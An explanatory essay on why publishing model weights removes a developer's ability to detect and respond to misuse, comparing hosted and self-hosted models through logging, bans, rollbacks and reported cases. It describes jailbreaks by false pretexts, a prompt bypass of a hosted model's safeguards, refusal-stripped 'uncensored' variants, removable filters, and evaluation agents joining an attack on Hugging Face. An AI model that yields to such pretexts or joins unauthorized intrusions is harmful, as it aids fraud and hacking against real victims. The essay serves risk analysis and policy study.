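# Why open-weight release removes detection and response as a misuse defense

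## Hosted models, downloadable weights and the kinds of misuse defense

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. A hosted model stays on its developer's servers, and people use it through an app or an API (an interface through which other programs send requests) without receiving the weights. ChatGPT and Claude run on hosted models, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo are open-weight. The choice between the two affects price, privacy, research and what a developer can do about people who use its model to cause harm.

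Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer find misuse of the copies that other people run (detection) or stop misuse that comes to light (response), because the copies send it no information and nobody can recall them. The developer's own defenses are then limited to whatever training put into the weights. Comparisons of open and hosted models, and decisions about whether to publish weights, should account for this loss and for how much of it other parties and better trained-in safeguards can make up.

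### What weights are and what it takes to run them

A trained language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. To run the model, software splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words), combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications, and gets a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. None of these steps requires the developer, so a copy of the file works on a machine with no internet connection and keeps working even if the developer changes its mind about releasing the model or goes out of business.

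The software for running a downloaded model is free. TechCrunch, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), names SGLang and vLLM as the most popular tools. Memory is the expensive part. A parameter takes two bytes at 16-bit precision, one byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, so its 16-bit version should need about 2.2 terabytes. A directory entry, TrustList's *Ergo launch*, lists that file at 2.22 terabytes and the most compressed one at 626 gigabytes.

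No home computer can hold that. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated the hardware cost for an earlier large model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. At 8-bit precision it needed at least eight Nvidia H100 processors at roughly $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before the cost of the servers. Renting machines from a cloud company avoids the upfront cost, and small models need much less hardware. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has about 28 billion parameters, which take up 14 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Adding the 20% that Solaiman and colleagues allow for working memory brings the total to about 17 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card.

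Most such models are not open source, though people often call them that. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets users do nearly anything with it. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report*, and some attach restrictive licences. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the description of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The distinction matters less for misuse than for research, because a criminal needs the weights but not the training code, and a licence restrains only people who care about breaching it.

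### Who publishes strong weights in late 2026

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks it first among open-weight models as of December 3, about three months behind the best hosted model. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 dates from September 4, according to *Artifacts Hub*, Interconnects' index of open models. Tencent released the weights of Hy4 on November 20, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B are both on Hugging Face, the largest *distribution platform*, a site where people download weights and modified versions of them. Hugging Face's *Models* page lists 3.19 million models.

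Amazon released Ergo on December 1, and Raschka puts it first among American open-weight models. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b earlier, in August 2025. Bengio and colleagues describe them as the company's first open-weight models since GPT-2 in 2019.

Thinking Machines Lab took a slower route with Inkling 2 Small. On November 5 it offered the model through its own service, with the weights closed, and said in *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) that it meant to publish them the following week, after outside safety testing. By December 1, Amazon (2026) was listing the model among the open-weight competitors to Ergo. Inkling 2 Small had a short *staged release*, in which the developer widens access in steps, for example from vetted testers to a monitored API to downloadable weights. Moonshot's sequence looked similar from the outside. It opened the hosted version on October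 23 and promised the weights by November 4 in its announcement on the Kimi site. During those twelve days, Moonshot could have withdrawn the model for everyone.

### Three ways to run a model, and who sees the requests

A developer can run a model on its own servers. Every request then arrives with an account attached, and the developer can read, store or refuse it. People can use a hosted model only this way, and they can use many open-weight models in a similar way too. For example, Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that customers can use Ergo on Bedrock, Amazon's hosting service, or download it and run it themselves.

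The model can also be run by a *third-party host*, a company other than the developer that serves open-weight models to customers from its own machines. The host sees the requests, but the developer does not. A good deal of open-weight use goes through such hosts. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, open-weight models filled eight of the top ten places by volume that month, according to Mozilla.

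In *self-hosting*, the user instead runs downloaded weights on hardware they control, so no provider sees the requests. Solaiman and colleagues include rented cloud machines, which is reasonable because the renter installs the model and the cloud company sells machine time without handling prompts. They use "local hosting" only for running a model on one's own computer.

A host that can see requests doesn't necessarily keep them. According to TrustList's entry, Amazon serves Ergo on Bedrock with "zero data retention". A host that stores nothing can still block a request as it arrives, but it has little to search afterwards. The user also chooses among the three. Most people will pick whatever is cheap and convenient, but a person with something to hide can pick the one where nobody else sees the requests.

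### Prevention, detection and response

Defenses against misuse differ in when they act, and in whether they travel with the weights.

*Training-time prevention* is any safeguard contained in the weights. The usual kind is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with answers that decline them. Developers can also leave hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot did something similar with K3.1 Pro, cutting hacking data before it released the weights. These safeguards are copied along with the weights, but they are vulnerable to *malicious fine-tuning*, which is further training of a released model to remove its safeguards or raise its harmful capabilities. *Tamper resistance* is how much effort a safeguard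 in the weights withstands before further training or editing removes it.

*Run-time prevention* uses filters and access checks around the model to block harmful requests and answers as they happen. Typically, a second, smaller model scores the prompt, the answer or both for danger, and stops the exchange if the score is too high. Identity checks and limits on how fast an account can send requests are also run-time prevention. Anthropic screens queries to its hosted models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work, according to an MIT Technology Review article that *Media Monitor* (2026) summarized. A developer can also publish its filters alongside the weights. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) think this is worth doing, but they call such filters trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

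*Detection* means finding misuse from records of use, while it is happening or afterward. A filter has to classify one exchange in a fraction of a second, but an analyst with logs can compare thousands of exchanges across weeks and accounts, and can use later information, such as a complaint from a victim.

*Response* means acting on misuse once somebody has found it, by banning accounts, warning victims, patching safeguards or withdrawing the model. Withdrawal also works on faults unrelated to misuse, as in the clearest example. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside testers found the new version sycophantic and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month when they wrote and which OpenAI could not have withdrawn in the same way.

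The table sets the four defenses against the three ways of running a model.

| Defense | Developer runs it | Third-party host runs it | User runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-time prevention | In force | In force, unless the host serves an altered version | In force until the user removes it |
| Run-time prevention | Developer's filters and checks | Host's filters and checks, if it has any | Only what the user chooses to leave on |
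| Detection | Developer's records | Host's records, if it keeps them | None by any provider |
| Response | Developer can ban, patch and withdraw | Host can ban, patch and withdraw on its own servers | None that reaches the user's copy |

### A fraudster with each kind of model

In this invented example, a man sends phishing emails that pretend to come from a bank and lead the reader to a false login page. Bengio and colleagues regard the use of AI for scams and fraud as well documented, but say that systematic data on how common it is are still limited.

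The phisher starts with a hosted model. He opens an account with an email address and a payment card, and asks for a message telling a customer of a certain bank that her account is locked. If refusal training stops him, he says that he teaches a course on email security and needs a realistic example. Some people do teach such courses and need such examples, so the model may well comply, and a run-time filter reading the same exchange would also have difficulty telling him from a real teacher. If both let the request through, they have delayed him by ten minutes.

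But one email is no use to him. He wants ten thousand, in several languages, each with a name and an employer filled in, and the company's records now make him easier to catch. A single message looks much like an honest notice from a bank, but ten thousand from one account, all built on one template and pointing to a login page, do not look like material for a training course. An analyst at the company can ban the account and search for others that use the same card or wording. The company can also warn the bank and adjust its filters to catch the email-course story the next time somebody uses it. The man may come back under another name, or the analyst may never notice him, but hosting gives the company a chance to catch him with each batch he sends.

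Now suppose he downloads a small open-weight model. Writing a plausible email doesn't require a very capable model, so one that fits on a graphics card is enough. This model may refuse him too, but he can reword the request as often as he likes with nobody counting the attempts. More likely, he looks for a version from which somebody else has already removed the refusals. Hugging Face lists 1.73 million downloads for one variant of Qwen3.8-27B labeled "Uncensored", against 7.52 million for Alibaba's original. Most of those downloads presumably have nothing to do with crime, but they suggest that he would not need to know how to fine-tune a model.

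The developer probably could not have done much to prevent this offense by changing the training data, because the offender needs only courteous business prose, and no developer will remove that from a training set. If the release came with a filter, he does not install it. He generates his ten thousand messages, and the only log is on his own disk. He has no account for anyone to ban. If the police later trace the emails to him and tell the developer which model he used, the developer can publish a safer successor and Hugging Face can take down the stripped variant, but the copy on his machine will still write the same emails.

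The fraudster still has to send the messages. Mail providers, the bank and the victims may notice the fraud then, but without seeing the prompts behind it.

The release may not have helped him much. Phishing is older than language models, and he could have used last year's open-weight model or written the template himself. The *marginal risk* of a release is the risk it adds beyond what people could do with other available tools. For bulk phishing that risk may be small, even though the developer has lost every means of finding and stopping him. That loss would matter more for a crime that the older tools could not help with.

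## What detection and response do for a hosted model

When a harmful request gets past a hosted model's filters, the provider can still find it in its records and act on it. Anthropic and OpenAI employ investigators for this work and publish accounts of what they catch. Outsiders therefore know a fair amount about this work, but nearly all of that information comes from companies describing their own performance.

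### From a stored request to a banned account

Detection and response depend on *logging*, the storage of requests, answers and details of the account that sent the requests. How long to store them is a commercial decision as well as a safety one, because some customers would rather the provider kept nothing. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required 30 days of data retention. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company admitted that the rule caused real problems with customers. It wanted the data to study and fix jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

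*Automated flagging* narrows the records to a set small enough for people to read. Classifiers, the small models that serve as run-time filters, flag exchanges as they happen, and other software searches stored traffic for patterns. Much misuse looks harmless one exchange at a time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that advertised more than 20 dating apps as fully human but used Claude to play the customers' matches. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud.

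A blocked request can also start an investigation. In May 2026, someone sought Claude's help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's biology classifier blocked every exchange connected with the application, but investigators kept looking, partly because the applicants planned to do the work at a military institute. They found a platform through which dozens of life scientists were reaching Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it, which the company would not have learned from the filter alone.

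Providers also get leads from other companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian group that was using ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams. WhatsApp had pointed OpenAI to the group. OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform, and Anthropic found a Kenyan account producing political tweets in batches of 50, written to look like spontaneous public opinion. Providers need these tips because each sees only part of an operation. Offenders combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and some use several models, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026).

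*Human investigation* begins with reading what the flagged account did and looking for other accounts that share its infrastructure or habits. In one case, Anthropic's investigators connected about 70 apparently independent news sites to one account, and that account to a French advertising agency. Investigators also have to decide whether the activity is misuse. The chikungunya research, for example, could have helped with vaccines, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm.

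Once the company has decided, it bans the accounts and often the organization behind them. It may also share indicators, such as domain names and network addresses, so that other companies can search their own systems for the same people. It may then warn victims, report to the authorities and patch its filters, or withdraw the model if the fault lies in the model as a whole.

### Two attacks in 2025

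Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to break into networks, copy data and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude analyzed the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand. The criminal demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and sometimes more.

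Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a classifier for this kind of activity, added another detection method and passed technical indicators to partners. The criminal lost a tool that had been doing the work of a team. But the ban could not recover the patient records and bank details he had already taken, so it mainly helped the organizations he would have attacked next.

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that it later identified as an espionage campaign and attributed, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Investigators confirmed a handful of break-ins. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were running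 defensive tests, and the model then carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

The attackers' heavy use of AI also helped expose them. Anthropic attributes the detection to the sustained nature of the attack, which at its peak involved thousands of requests, often several per second. Hackers typing their own commands would have left no such record with an AI company.

During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It gave no start date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot tell how long the group had operated before anyone noticed. Anthropic also found signs that the operators had passed their access to some networks to other teams. Banning a Claude account does not remove an intruder from a company's servers, so for organizations already breached, the warning probably mattered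 more than the ban.

### What a ban achieves

Anthropic's 2026 report covers activity that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and the results of its bans vary a great deal.

A company that hosts its AI model can sometimes detect and stop misuse early enough to prevent most of the harm. It can see an influence campaign while the operators are still writing the material, before any of it reaches a social network. A French agency's fake news sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of the articles Anthropic identified had drawn little response from real readers. In June 2026, Anthropic banned a commercial surveillance vendor's account while the vendor's tool for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf was still a pilot.

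Other detections came late. In the spring of 2026, a lone French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month, using Claude only through API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. An API key is the credential that a customer's software uses to access the model, so his requests appeared under the names of legitimate businesses. He broke into at least 14 of his 42 targets and took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions.

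Banned users also come back. The operator of the virology platform regained access within days of the May bans, and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities. A man in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake political news went through 29 accounts. Anthropic expects him to try again and has built detection around how he works, which is harder to change than an email address. Anthropic also banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it traced to Alibaba, which was using Claude's answers to train its own models, but the traffic quickly moved to another pool. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a likely Russian influence operation that returned after an earlier disruption.

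When a banned operator returns, investigators can learn more about its work. The ban on the virology platform did not end the project, but Anthropic learned from the platform's renewed activity that the chikungunya research had moved beyond a funding proposal and that the operator was now sending biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

In some cases the provider could stop only the part of the work that ran through its servers. A consultant in Mali used Claude to write software for a state surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The system runs on the intelligence service's own premises, with local models. Anthropic could end the engineering help, but the system stayed in use. A group in northern Yemen that had used Claude to develop rocket guidance software had already built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

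So a ban usually delays offenders and makes misuse somewhat harder, and its value depends on how many return and how soon. The providers' figures cannot show this, because they count only the misuse the companies caught. OpenAI had disrupted and reported over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. A higher number the following year could mean more misuse, better detection or a greater willingness to report. Anthropic describes its published cases as its most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. Only one of them involved Fable or the related Mythos models. That may be because those models have strong safeguards, or because the company missed other misuse of them.

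### Whether logging deters attackers

A provider might prevent some misuse by keeping records that could expose attackers. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that the risk of exposure helped limit hackers' use of AI agents until Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a capable open-weight model they could run in private. Even an attacker who kept his account open and talked a hosted model into helping left a log. If the provider found it later, defenders would learn his methods, goals and targets. This can hurt an attacker more than losing an account, because an exposed method may stop working against everyone, and victims can use the list of targets to work out where to look.

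This seems plausible to me for a careful attacker, but there is little evidence because we can't count the people who stay away.

Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security offers a more mundane explanation in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*: attackers want to use AI at scale but mostly lack the skill to do it well. Logging also failed to deter the Chinese group of 2025 or a Russian espionage operation that used Claude against Ukrainian and other European governments, even though state spies ought to fear exposure more than most people.

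On the other hand, many of the people Anthropic caught had taken trouble to hide who they were. Some only wanted to get past the company's regional restrictions, but others also disguised the purpose of their work, which suggests they worried about who might read it. Logging probably keeps some cautious attackers away from hosted models, but nobody has measured how many. Saxe wants defenders to get the best models quickly, even if attackers sometimes reach them too, and does not treat deterrence as the main remedy.

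### Working out who did it

Logs can also help identify an attacker, because people tell a model things they would never put in a phishing email. Three Iranian propaganda operations registered their Claude accounts with foreign phone numbers and hid their location, but their staff repeatedly named their employers and jobs in conversation. Anthropic used those remarks, along with public sources, to tie each operation to a particular state body.

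This kind of evidence is new for weapons programs. Governments and United Nations panels have traditionally pieced together information about such programs from recovered hardware and public records. In the Yemeni case, Anthropic could see that a test launch had apparently failed, because the engineers came back within hours to ask Claude why.

Attribution from logs has weaknesses. An attacker using a stolen API key looks at first like the customer who owns it. Anthropic could not name the organization behind a Chinese project to design defenses against torpedoes, even though it had the project's drafts. Outsiders mostly have to trust the company's reading of evidence they cannot see, though some of it has independent support. Microsoft published a report in July 2026 on the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Anthropic attributes to the Russian operation.

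The same access raises a privacy problem. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A search like that may find a weapons program, but it also exposes to a company the unpublished work of many people who were doing nothing wrong.

### Learning what to fix

A provider that investigates misuse learns which safeguards failed, and if it hosts the model, it can change them for every user at once. After the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began working on ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier. In a later case, Claude refused to write a report for Chinese police on people the police considered threats to stability, but complied when the user tried again. The resulting guidance named ten private citizens to target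 for "control". Anthropic says it is using such failures to develop new safeguards and train its models.

Outside researchers also find jailbreaks, and the company needs a way to decide which to fix first. Anthropic has drafted a scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily someone could learn of it. In one worked example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, would score high if no one else knew about the flaw. It would score zero today, since the flaw became public in December 2021 and every scanner already detects it.

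When a filter can't solve a misuse problem, a company that hosts a model can restrict who uses it. Anthropic's investigators found two researchers using Claude to redesign venoms and toxins. Its biology classifier, built to keep known weapons from novices, had let most of the work through. A stricter filter would also have blocked legitimate scientists, because similar research can produce painkillers. Anthropic concluded that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users. It can apply that rule to a model already in service because it controls access.

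### Taking a model back

Users did not have to do anything when OpenAI rolled back the April 2025 GPT-4o update, the case that Casper and colleagues describe, because they had no copy of the model to replace or delete. The rollback prevented further conversations with the faulty version but could not undo earlier ones.

Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was larger and much more contentious. The two products, both released on June 9, share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards through prompting, and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit.

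The US government learned of their report, and in a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export either model to any foreign person. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the requirement covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

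Anthropic complied but objected. It argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. If the results are right, the shutdown removed very little capability from attackers, who could have switched to another model immediately.

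During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government allowed a group of US organizations to resume using Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and advance copies of its threat reports. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

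The ability to shut the model off worldwide within hours would have been very valuable if the jailbreak had given attackers something new and dangerous. But nobody had accused the customers who lost access of misuse, and they had no say in the decision. The decision wasn't Anthropic's alone either, because a government with authority over a provider can force it to withdraw a model. A narrower shutdown would have required Anthropic to know each user's nationality, and so to collect more information about all of them. Anyone running downloaded weights on their own machine could keep working during the shutdown.

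## The argument that release removes both

Anthropic and OpenAI can ban accounts, change filters and withdraw models because users send requests to the companies' servers and have no copy of the model to use instead. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who self-hosts the model has a copy and doesn't send requests to the developer. The argument that this removes detection and response has five premises.

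1. To find misuse in records of use, a developer needs a point through which the use passes.
2. Self-hosted use passes through no point that the developer controls.
3. To respond to misuse, a developer needs access it can revoke or software it can change.
4. A developer can neither recall downloaded copies nor force an update onto them.
5. Whoever runs a downloaded model can switch off any filters that came with it.

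After an open-weight release, the developer cannot detect misuse because it cannot observe how the model is used and has no records to search. It also cannot respond, because it can neither revoke access nor change the software users run. Users control any run-time filters as well, so the developer is left with only training-time prevention.

The premise about response is a little too strong, because a company can warn a bank or call the police without controlling the model. But it has to know whom to warn, and hosted providers learn that largely from their logs. A developer that hears about an attack some other way can still pass on a warning, though by then the victim may already know.

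### Where the argument comes from

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a position paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), contains the parts of the argument in its list of five properties that distinguish open-weight models from closed ones: more people can get the model; they can customize it more freely, which includes training away its safeguards; they can run and adapt it on their own hardware; the developer cannot rescind access once the weights are out; and the developer cannot monitor or moderate its use. The paper has 25 authors, some of them from organizations that publish or support open models, such as Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla.

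The paper does not use these properties to argue against release. A hospital can analyze patient records with a local model because no AI company sees the requests, and a fraudster gets the same privacy.

Kapoor and colleagues are more careful about monitoring in their text than in their heading, which uses the word "inability". They note that a third-party host such as Together knows which models it is serving, so a developer might arrange some monitoring with it. The premise about self-hosting does not cover such hosts, so they need separate treatment.

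Later work mostly repeats this argument but is more precise about when the developer loses control. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) writes that the developer keeps no operational control once the weights are publicly available.

Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, accepts the argument too, in a guide for open-weight developers that it wrote with Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organization. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) says that once weights are released, developers can no longer observe how people use them, detect patterns of abuse or trace an incident to its source. Z.ai gives away its best models and has little commercial reason to exaggerate this problem, so its admission carries more weight than the same statement from Anthropic would.

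### Licences, updates, deletions and leaks

A licence can forbid misuse of a model's weights, but it does not let the developer revoke access to them after release. Meta attached an acceptable use policy to its Llama models, and in late 2024 Reuters reported that the Chinese military had used Llama to develop AI tools. Meta answered that any such use was unauthorized. Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* reports that Meta did not reply when asked how, and how often, it enforced its terms. The article found no public case of enforcement.

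The policy gave Meta the right to complain of a breach of contract, but a complaint does not stop a program running on someone else's computer. Some licences do not give the developer even that right. As noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) mentions, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence. That licence permits almost any use.

Restrictions on who may download a model have the same weakness. Kapoor and colleagues cite LLaMA 1, which Meta released in March 2023 with limits on access, as proof that a developer can hardly enforce or verify such limits. Users can also pass weights directly to each other, even if the developer objects.

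A voluntary update works better, but mainly for faults that the user also wants fixed. If an open-weight model turned out to encourage self-harm, as GPT-4o did after an update that OpenAI later reversed, the developer could publish a corrected version. A company using the old version in a customer chatbot would have good reason to switch, though Tse and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees it would. A fraudster gains nothing from added refusals. He might install the new version because it writes better, but he could still use the old one for anything the new one refused.

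Filters have the same problem. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai surrounded GLM-5.3 with systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and also trained it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, so a self-hosting user would have to set up the screening and monitoring and leave them on. Meta's "safety layer" for Llama was an optional download, so users could avoid it by not downloading it.

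Deleting a model from its download page does more than a licence or an update, because it affects people who do not yet have a copy. Bengio and colleagues consider removal a significant barrier to many casual offenders. However, anyone who has already saved the file still has it and can upload it elsewhere.

In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced that it would ban models made to reproduce the likeness of real people. Payment companies had pressed it to act, and its users had made nonconsensual pornography with such models. Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users organized on Discord to archive them and put more than 5,000 on Hugging Face. Civitai had removed the models from its own site, but by announcing the ban in advance it had also let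 people know which ones to save.

Hugging Face has had similar trouble with text models. In early October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised its use for offensive hacking. A month later, Stokel-Walker found another GLM-5.3 version from the same uploader, also with its refusals removed, still on the site (*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, 2026). Better moderation might have caught the second model, but it would not have removed copies of the first that people had already downloaded.

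The last hard case is a leaked closed model, which the developer never released. The developer can still see what its customers do through the API, but it can't monitor or update a thief's copy. The premises apply because someone else has the weights, whether or not the developer agreed to it. A company that relies on detection and response therefore also relies on its computer security.

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. A theft could be worse than an ordinary release because the best closed models are more capable than the best open ones. A developer that expected to keep its filters may also have put less effort into safeguards that work without them. But a thief might keep the weights private, in which case far fewer people would have them than after a public release.

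### Where the conclusion stops

The premises support the conclusion that the developer loses detection and response for copies that other people run. Commentators often go further and say that nobody can detect or stop the misuse. Travis Lanham, technology chief of the security company Armadin, told Axios that an attacker running GLM-5.2 locally could operate with "zero visibility to any provider or defender". A 2026 explainer for people in biosecurity policy is titled *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*.

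Lanham is right about providers if the attacker self-hosts. His claim about defenders holds only if the offense leaves no trace outside the model's prompts, which is false for hacking, because the attacker still has to enter a network whose owner may notice. Casper and colleagues make the safer claim that open-weight models generally cannot be "centrally monitored". Other parties can still see parts of what happens, though none sees every request, as a developer hosting the model would.

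The weaker conclusion still matters a great deal, because a victim usually sees an attack only after it has started.

### Danger that grows after the release

A developer tests a model before release with the tools available at the time. The weights then stay the same while much around them changes, so a release that was reasonable at the time may look worse two years later, and the developer cannot reverse it. Tse and colleagues call such releases "one-directional" because a company can later release the weights of a closed model but cannot withdraw weights it has already released.

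The danger can grow as modification becomes cheaper. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) divided the relevant research into work that reduces the computing cost of fine-tuning and work that helps more people share that cost. Both kinds help small laboratories adapt a model to their own language or field, but they also make malicious fine-tuning affordable for people who could not have paid for it when the model was released. An old safeguard can therefore become easier to remove even if the original file does not change.

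Skill may also become less of an obstacle. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a 2026 forum post, argues that a capable AI agent can do much of the engineering needed to get around a safeguard. If so, someone attacking an old model need not understand how it works, because a newer model can do that part. The main remaining obstacle would be cost.

Further training can also bring out abilities that the first version lacked. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on a large body of text. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. GLM-5.3 did far better than that would suggest. According to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), the model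 built 50 working exploits in 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to restrict to selected partners.

This example shows that a test of GLM-5.2 in June could not have set an upper limit on what its base model would support by August. A hacker who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June would not necessarily have been able to turn it into GLM-5.3, because Z.ai has specialists and a great deal of computing power. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups for the same reason.

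The amount of dangerous knowledge in the world also grows. The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* gives an example from biology. As scientists design more dangerous viruses and the designs become public, a model that helps amateurs use public knowledge becomes more hazardous, even if nobody modifies it. The post's author thinks the benefits of open weights for safety research may outweigh a large loss of life at that level of capability, and declines to campaign for or against open release.

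A released model can also become safer over time, because software companies fix the flaws it can exploit, defenders get better tools, and newer models may make it irrelevant to a serious attacker. But the developer has to predict before release whether the risk will rise or fall, whereas a company that hosts its model can watch what happens and change its decision.

### Misuse that goes uncounted

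Much of the public evidence about AI misuse comes from companies that host models. Anthropic was able to publish its account of the 2025 espionage campaign because it had the logs. Z.ai could not write an equivalent report about self-hosted copies of GLM-5.2, because it has no logs of their use. Misuse of self-hosted copies becomes public when an offender talks about his methods, or when investigators find the model on his computer or recognize its traces in an attack.

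The resulting bias could be large. Suppose that 100 groups misuse hosted models and another 100 misuse models they run themselves. If the companies catch and publish 20 cases from the first group, while outsiders learn about two from the second, the public record will contain ten times as many cases of hosted misuse, even though the true numbers are equal. The ratio of published cases is the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the two chances of a case becoming public. Nobody knows either chance, so researchers cannot calculate the true ratio from the published cases. They also cannot assume that including the missing cases would show more misuse of open models than of hosted ones.

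Even a victim with good technical staff may not know what attacked it. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company said it could not tell whether the attacker had used a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one (quoted on Simon Willison's weblog). The agents turned out to be OpenAI's, running in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, later reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 of them had joined the attack. That count would probably have been impossible without OpenAI's records. If a criminal had carried out the same attack with self-hosted weights, Hugging Face might still not know which kind of model was used.

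Advertisements also don't reliably show whether a service uses an open-weight model. Researchers at ThreatDown found that Kriminal.ai, which offers criminals a chatbot with "no filters, no guardrails", was reselling jailbroken access to Grok, a hosted model, as reported by Todd in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*. Its advertising sounds like a description of an open-weight model with its refusals removed. The security company Sophos found a similar subscription, Luciferus, for sale on a hacking forum, according to Markovic (2026) in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*. Neither service should be counted as open-weight misuse based on its marketing alone.

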